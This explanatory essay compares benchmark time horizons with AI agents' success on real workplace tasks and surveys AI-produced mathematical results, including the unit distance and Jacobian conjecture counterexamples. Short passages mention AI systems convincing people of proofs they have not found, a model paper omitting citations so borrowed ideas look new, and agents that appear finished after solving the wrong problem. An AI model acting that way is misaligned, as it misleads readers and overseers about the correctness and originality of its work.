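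Naam also makes the comparison with the best models on September 1, which have a converted horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These larger ratios are less fair because they compare the best available model with whatever the employees were using.

OpenAI's published rates point to a horizon of about 12 minutes, which seems implausibly short for agents that complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks. Placing the rate for each of OpenAI's two bands at the band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives two points for each month, enough to draw METR's logistic curve.

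| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last row is a rough estimate because it extends the curve far below two hours, but it is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's figures. It also supports Naam's claim that the 80% horizon on real work has grown slowly. The 50% horizon grew much faster, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's latest tasks. Agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve and held down the 80% horizon. METR has itself pointed out this weakness in the 80% figure.

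METR's directly measured horizons give a smaller gap than Naam's conversion. In May 2026, METR estimated that the best public models had horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%, both around five and a half times OpenAI's October figures in the table. By November, the latest models had a reported 50% horizon of about a working week, or 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. The models that OpenAI's researchers used in October probably had 50% horizons between these two. A 5- to 18-fold gap is still large, but a good part of Naam's factor of 33 may come from the conversion.

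### Replies to Naam

One of the objections Naam's essay responds to is that some of the employees' requests are impossible. An employee might ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist, or to use data it has no permission to open. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its collection, but they remain in a company's records. Impossible requests have the strongest effect at high success rates. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

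OpenAI's October rates show how much this might matter. The table gives the horizons for possible requests, assuming that the same share of requests is impossible at every length.

| Impossible requests | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes |

Allowing for a plausible number of impossible requests would therefore make the 80% horizon a few times longer. Impossible requests could explain a factor of 33 only if they made up more than half of the total, and experienced researchers are unlikely to make that many. A colleague could often complete a vague request by asking a question or guessing what was meant, so if an agent can't, the failure is at least partly the agent's.

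Differences in how task length is measured could explain much more of the gap with METR's measured horizons. METR times people who are new to a project. It is uncertain whether OpenAI's estimates are based on its own experienced staff, but if they are, they would be shorter for the same work. On the booking program, the freelancer took eight times as long as the in-house programmer, and a difference that large would account for most of the gap.

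The November success rates also count only tasks completed without intervention. METR's agents get no help, but they have complete instructions and can keep working until they run out of time or tokens. A researcher watching an agent may step in after ten minutes because it is slow or the plan has changed, even though the agent might have succeeded without help.

Anthropic ran into a similar difficulty with records from Claude Code, its coding agent. About 99.9% of the stretches in which Claude worked without stopping were shorter than 42 minutes, at a time when METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. These figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Claude Code also stops to ask questions, which shortens the stretches without making the agent less capable.

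Task selection could bias the comparison in either direction. Researchers may do the quick, familiar jobs themselves and give agents the awkward ones, which would make agents look worse than they are. They may also avoid delegating anything they expect an agent to ruin, which would make agents look better. Naam points out that benchmark tasks are selected too, because a program has to be able to score them, and this leaves out much of the mess of ordinary work. Both kinds of selection may be present at once, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

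Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable success rates, and uses little of its data for that reason. The 26% figure can't replace the missing rates, for the reasons already given.

Despite these objections, a weaker form of Naam's central point holds. Employers can't assume that an agent with a week-long horizon on METR's tasks will complete a week of their own work, and OpenAI's records are good evidence against that assumption. But the factor of 33 is poor evidence that models have a thirty-third of the ability benchmarks suggest, because much of it could come from how each side counts time and success.

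### Why ordinary work is harder

In METR's tests, missing information affects people and agents alike, but at work the person has an advantage from past experience. Epoch's designer has presumably made many charts for Epoch and heard what colleagues thought of them, whereas Fable 5.1 had only the examples it was given. The booking program's own programmer may remember the quirk in the email code, but an agent has to discover it.

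A request also rarely contains the whole goal. The owner of the booking program doesn't mention when the reminders should arrive, because it seems obvious. METR has to specify what counts as success in its tasks, or the scoring would be unfair. In ordinary work, the agent has to find that out as part of the task, and if it confidently solves the wrong problem, it may look as if it has finished.

Feedback can be slow as well. If nobody tests the reminders, the first sign of trouble may be a customer turning up on the wrong day. Agents do well at monitoring training runs, perhaps partly because a run gives them a steady supply of numbers to compare with what the researchers expected.

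METR's original study rated its tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether mistakes are irreversible, whether attempts use up a limited resource, and whether success is hard to recognize. Messiness lowered models' performance more than people's, but models improved at about the same rate on messy tasks as on tidy ones.

The remaining explanation is that reinforcement learning needs reliable checks, which makes it hard to train models to choose a research direction, because the results may take months to arrive and experts may still disagree about them. On this view, models do well on benchmarks partly because developers train them on the same kind of easily checked task.

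Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse models being worse at a task with models improving slowly at it. Todd thinks models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify, because verifiability is a matter of degree, the usual training methods still work when feedback is slower, and skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. The change METR reported, from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar in a year, fits this argument, though it comes from a single task with human graders.

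OpenAI's results by kind of work are hard to explain by verifiability alone. Developers can test much inference and serving code automatically, yet agents succeeded at it only a quarter of the time. This code has to fit into a large private system and run fast on particular machines, so missing context may matter more than a lack of ways to check the work. OpenAI could test this by giving agents the same serving tasks with and without notes from the engineers who maintain the system. If the notes made little difference, better access to company information would help agents less than its advocates hope.

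## Solved mathematical problems as evidence of reasoning

An agent can work on an open mathematical problem without a company's private notes, since the statement may fit on one line and most of the relevant theory is published. An open problem is also a stronger test of novelty than an altered school problem, because there is no solution for a model to copy. Experts or software can check a proof line by line and reject one that only sounds right.

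A problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. AI tools helped move about 100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős into the "solved" column of a website that tracks them, but Scientific American reported that most of this help was literature search. In some cases, ChatGPT had found a forgotten solution. The best-known Erdős problem that AI has solved is different, because most experts believed the opposite of what the model proved.

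### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has about 2n such pairs. Erdős got more by choosing a distance that occurs more often and shrinking the grid until that distance equals 1. Around any point in a large grid, eight others lie at distance √5 (a knight's move in chess), 16 at √65 and 32 at √1105. His construction gives roughly n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c, and the term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows.

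Erdős conjectured that for any fixed ε above zero, every large enough set of n points in the plane has fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. For some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof. It starts by treating each grid point as a complex number a + bi, with a and b whole numbers. In this system 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 and 17 split in the same way. For each of these primes there are two factors to choose from, which doubles the number of grid points at a given distance, so the count is 8 for 5, 16 for 5 × 13 and 32 for 5 × 13 × 17. But each further doubling needs a larger prime,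 and so a much larger grid.

The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. In richer systems, called number fields, one prime can split into f pairs of factors, where f grows with the size of the system. The number of equal distances then grows exponentially with f, and so does the number of points. If a system gives n = A^f points and each has about B^f others at distance 1, the number of pairs is about

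n^(1 + ln B / ln A)

The extra part of the exponent doesn't depend on f, so it never shrinks. The conjecture is false if B stays above 1.

These points lie in f planes at once, and the construction keeps only one plane, which would normally change the distances. The proof avoids this by using fields in which a number with length 1 in one plane has length 1 in all of them. The numbers in a field can also become sparser as f grows, which would make B less than 1. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build infinite sequences of fields in which this doesn't happen.

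The improvement is tiny, adding about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ to the exponent in Alon and colleagues' worked example. Will Sawin, one of Alon's co-authors, then raised this to 0.014, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026). At 0.014, multiplying the number of points by 1,000 raises the number of pairs per point by about 10%. The best proven upper bound is still about n^(4/3).

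### What the model reused and what it added

Much of the proof was already in the literature. Mathematicians had built similar sequences of fields with the required splitting primes, and had used them to design codes and pack spheres. A paper by Ellenberg and Venkatesh contains a step similar to the one that produces many numbers of length 1. The new part was applying these tools to unit distances while letting the size of the field grow without limit.

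That step is less obvious than it may sound. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one richer field and take more and more points from it. Every such field gives the same bound Erdős found, so nothing suggests that larger fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another co-author, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size. Tsimerman had also thought of using growing fields, but they are hard to handle and often lead nowhere.

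OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory involved, to look for errors in the proof, and he soon concluded that it was correct. All nine mathematicians signed the shorter version, which is a few pages long and written for readers with graduate training in the subject. They also simplified the argument. For example, the model had controlled how several primes split at once, but controlling one was enough.

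Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down, an expert without them could try every sequence of k bits, so the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof from the right hints. Ten bits give about a thousand sequences, and thirty give about a billion. Gowers suspects that this proof needs only a few short hints, such as to look for a counterexample and to let the fields grow. A model with broad mathematical knowledge that can keep trying ideas for as long as needed would have an advantage on problems like this. Even so, Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

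Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same nine people, had someone gathered them a month earlier to look for a counterexample, would have found one with about as much work as they spent on the model's. Nobody had a reason to gather them. So the model supplied the decision to search in an unpopular direction, as well as the technique. Its written reasoning fits this account. Most of it consists of attempts at a counterexample, and Arul Shankar describes the model running through many ideas and then becoming methodical once it had the crucial one. (As written reasoning, this is only a partial record of the search.)

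### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, (x, y) → (x, y + x²) has the inverse (x, y) → (x, y − x²). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map has an inverse near any given point, but it may not have a single inverse that works everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, says that a polynomial map whose determinant is a non-zero constant always has a polynomial inverse.

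In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Fortune (2026) reported that others had verified the counterexample by the next morning. Verifying it requires little more than calculus, which means computing nine derivatives, confirming that the determinant is constant, and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of code for this check.

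In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao noted that the map is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A rough count shows how large that search would be. The formula begins with (1 + xy)³z, which has degree 7, and three general polynomials of that degree in three variables have 360 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ maps to try. Some idea of where to look must have narrowed the search, but verifying the map doesn't show how much of that idea came from Mathew, Alpöge or the model.

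### From single cases to a count

Two famous successes don't show how often models fail. Wood made this point about the unit distance result, and it also applies to the ten long-stalled problems that OpenAI solved with an internal version of its Astra model. OpenAI said each cost under $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them.

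On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that an internal model had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried and made at least some progress on 9%. The model would probably fail on any particular open problem, though few mathematicians could solve 6% of a list covering most of their subject.

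OpenAI withdrew three papers and revised 14 more within a day, according to Retraction Watch, as cited in *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026). By October 10, 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

One paper concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. These zeros govern how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The model gave a 199-page proof, with a Lean version, that no zero has real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin region beside the line with real part 1, and that region narrows as the imaginary part grows. Six weeks later, Alpöge proved the full hypothesis, working with internal Claude models.

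Companies choose which problems to try and which results to publicise. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) partly avoids this selection bias by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them, then checking which have been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

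The ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which is related to its importance but also favours old problems with familiar names. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead has language models compare the importance of problems in pairs. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI's release addressed 90 of the 500. Both lists contain many recent results, which is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses.

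djbinder's count is weaker evidence of what models do alone, because it includes solutions by people with heavy AI help. Epoch AI is stricter in its own collection of open problems. It declined to credit AI with one solution because the authors couldn't draw a sharp line between their reasoning and the model's.

In May, Gowers and Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, said they were less astonished by the unit distance result once they learned it was a counterexample, since they could imagine a machine finding one by trying many things. But counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, and 21% of the results in OpenAI's release. Models therefore aren't succeeding mainly because they are good at finding counterexamples. They could still be succeeding mainly on problems that need only a few short,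 well-chosen hints, since those can lead to proofs as well as counterexamples.

### Reused techniques and the parrot criticism

The newer proofs also draw heavily on existing methods. Leech and colleagues report that the 199-page paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative, and also recalled the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they apply repeatedly.

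These results bear most directly on the claim about recombination, one of four that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot". A proof made by haphazardly stitching together likely words would almost never pass a line-by-line check. Narrow pattern matching also explains the unit distance result poorly. Earlier writing on the problem mostly treated the conjecture as true, so a model that followed the most familiar pattern would have tried to prove it.

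Critics can still point out that the models largely recombine known techniques in new ways, but much human mathematics does the same. Shankar called the unit distance argument a very "human" proof, though an extremely ingenious one. Recombination in this broad sense therefore no longer distinguishes the models from the people who check their work.

The solved problems don't refute the claim about meaning, which concerns only systems trained on text alone. A critic can add that a system may produce a correct proof without connecting the symbols to anything beyond them. There may now be even more reason to worry about misled readers. Wood expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one, and thinks mathematicians aren't prepared for this. Wood also noticed that the model's paper didn't cite closely related work, so a reader could mistake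 borrowed ideas for new ones.

### How far the ease of checking carries over

Even in mathematics, checking is sometimes slow. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February 2026 and reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Lean removes much of that work, but it checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to confirm that this statement matches the original question, which for the result on zeros means reading nine lines. The booking program has no comparable specification until someone decides when the reminders should arrive.

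Mathematics also involves more than solving problems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a paper whose real innovation was its new definitions, which other mathematicians went on to use, rather than the theorem those definitions made possible. Judging whether a definition is fruitful may take years and has no automatic check, so it resembles the workplace judgement tasks on which models do worse. Gowers nevertheless expects AI to become good at building theories soon.

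### Whether these were long tasks

The models spent less time on the problems than the problems' age might suggest. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The result on zeros did not follow the standard procedure. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to reach a proposed solution to another famous problem in September. For the unit distance proof, Alon and colleagues say only that the model generated it "in one shot".

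These tasks clearly take people a long time, but nobody can say exactly how long. The unit distance problem stayed open for 80 years, but for many of those years people were trying to prove the wrong answer. Epoch AI asks contributors to *FrontierMath* to guess how long the best-placed mathematician would need for a 50% chance of success. This measure resembles METR's time horizon, except that no one can time people on a problem that nobody has solved.

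The 4,000 problems are separate tasks rather than one long one, but the steps within a proof depend on one another, and sometimes whole papers do too. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either would invalidate it.

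By this standard the hardest proofs are long-horizon tasks, and they are strong evidence that models can sustain a chain of dependent reasoning. But they lack other difficulties that make office work long. A math problem doesn't change while the model works on it, and a failed idea wastes only time, whereas an agent that emails customers the wrong date can't take the message back.
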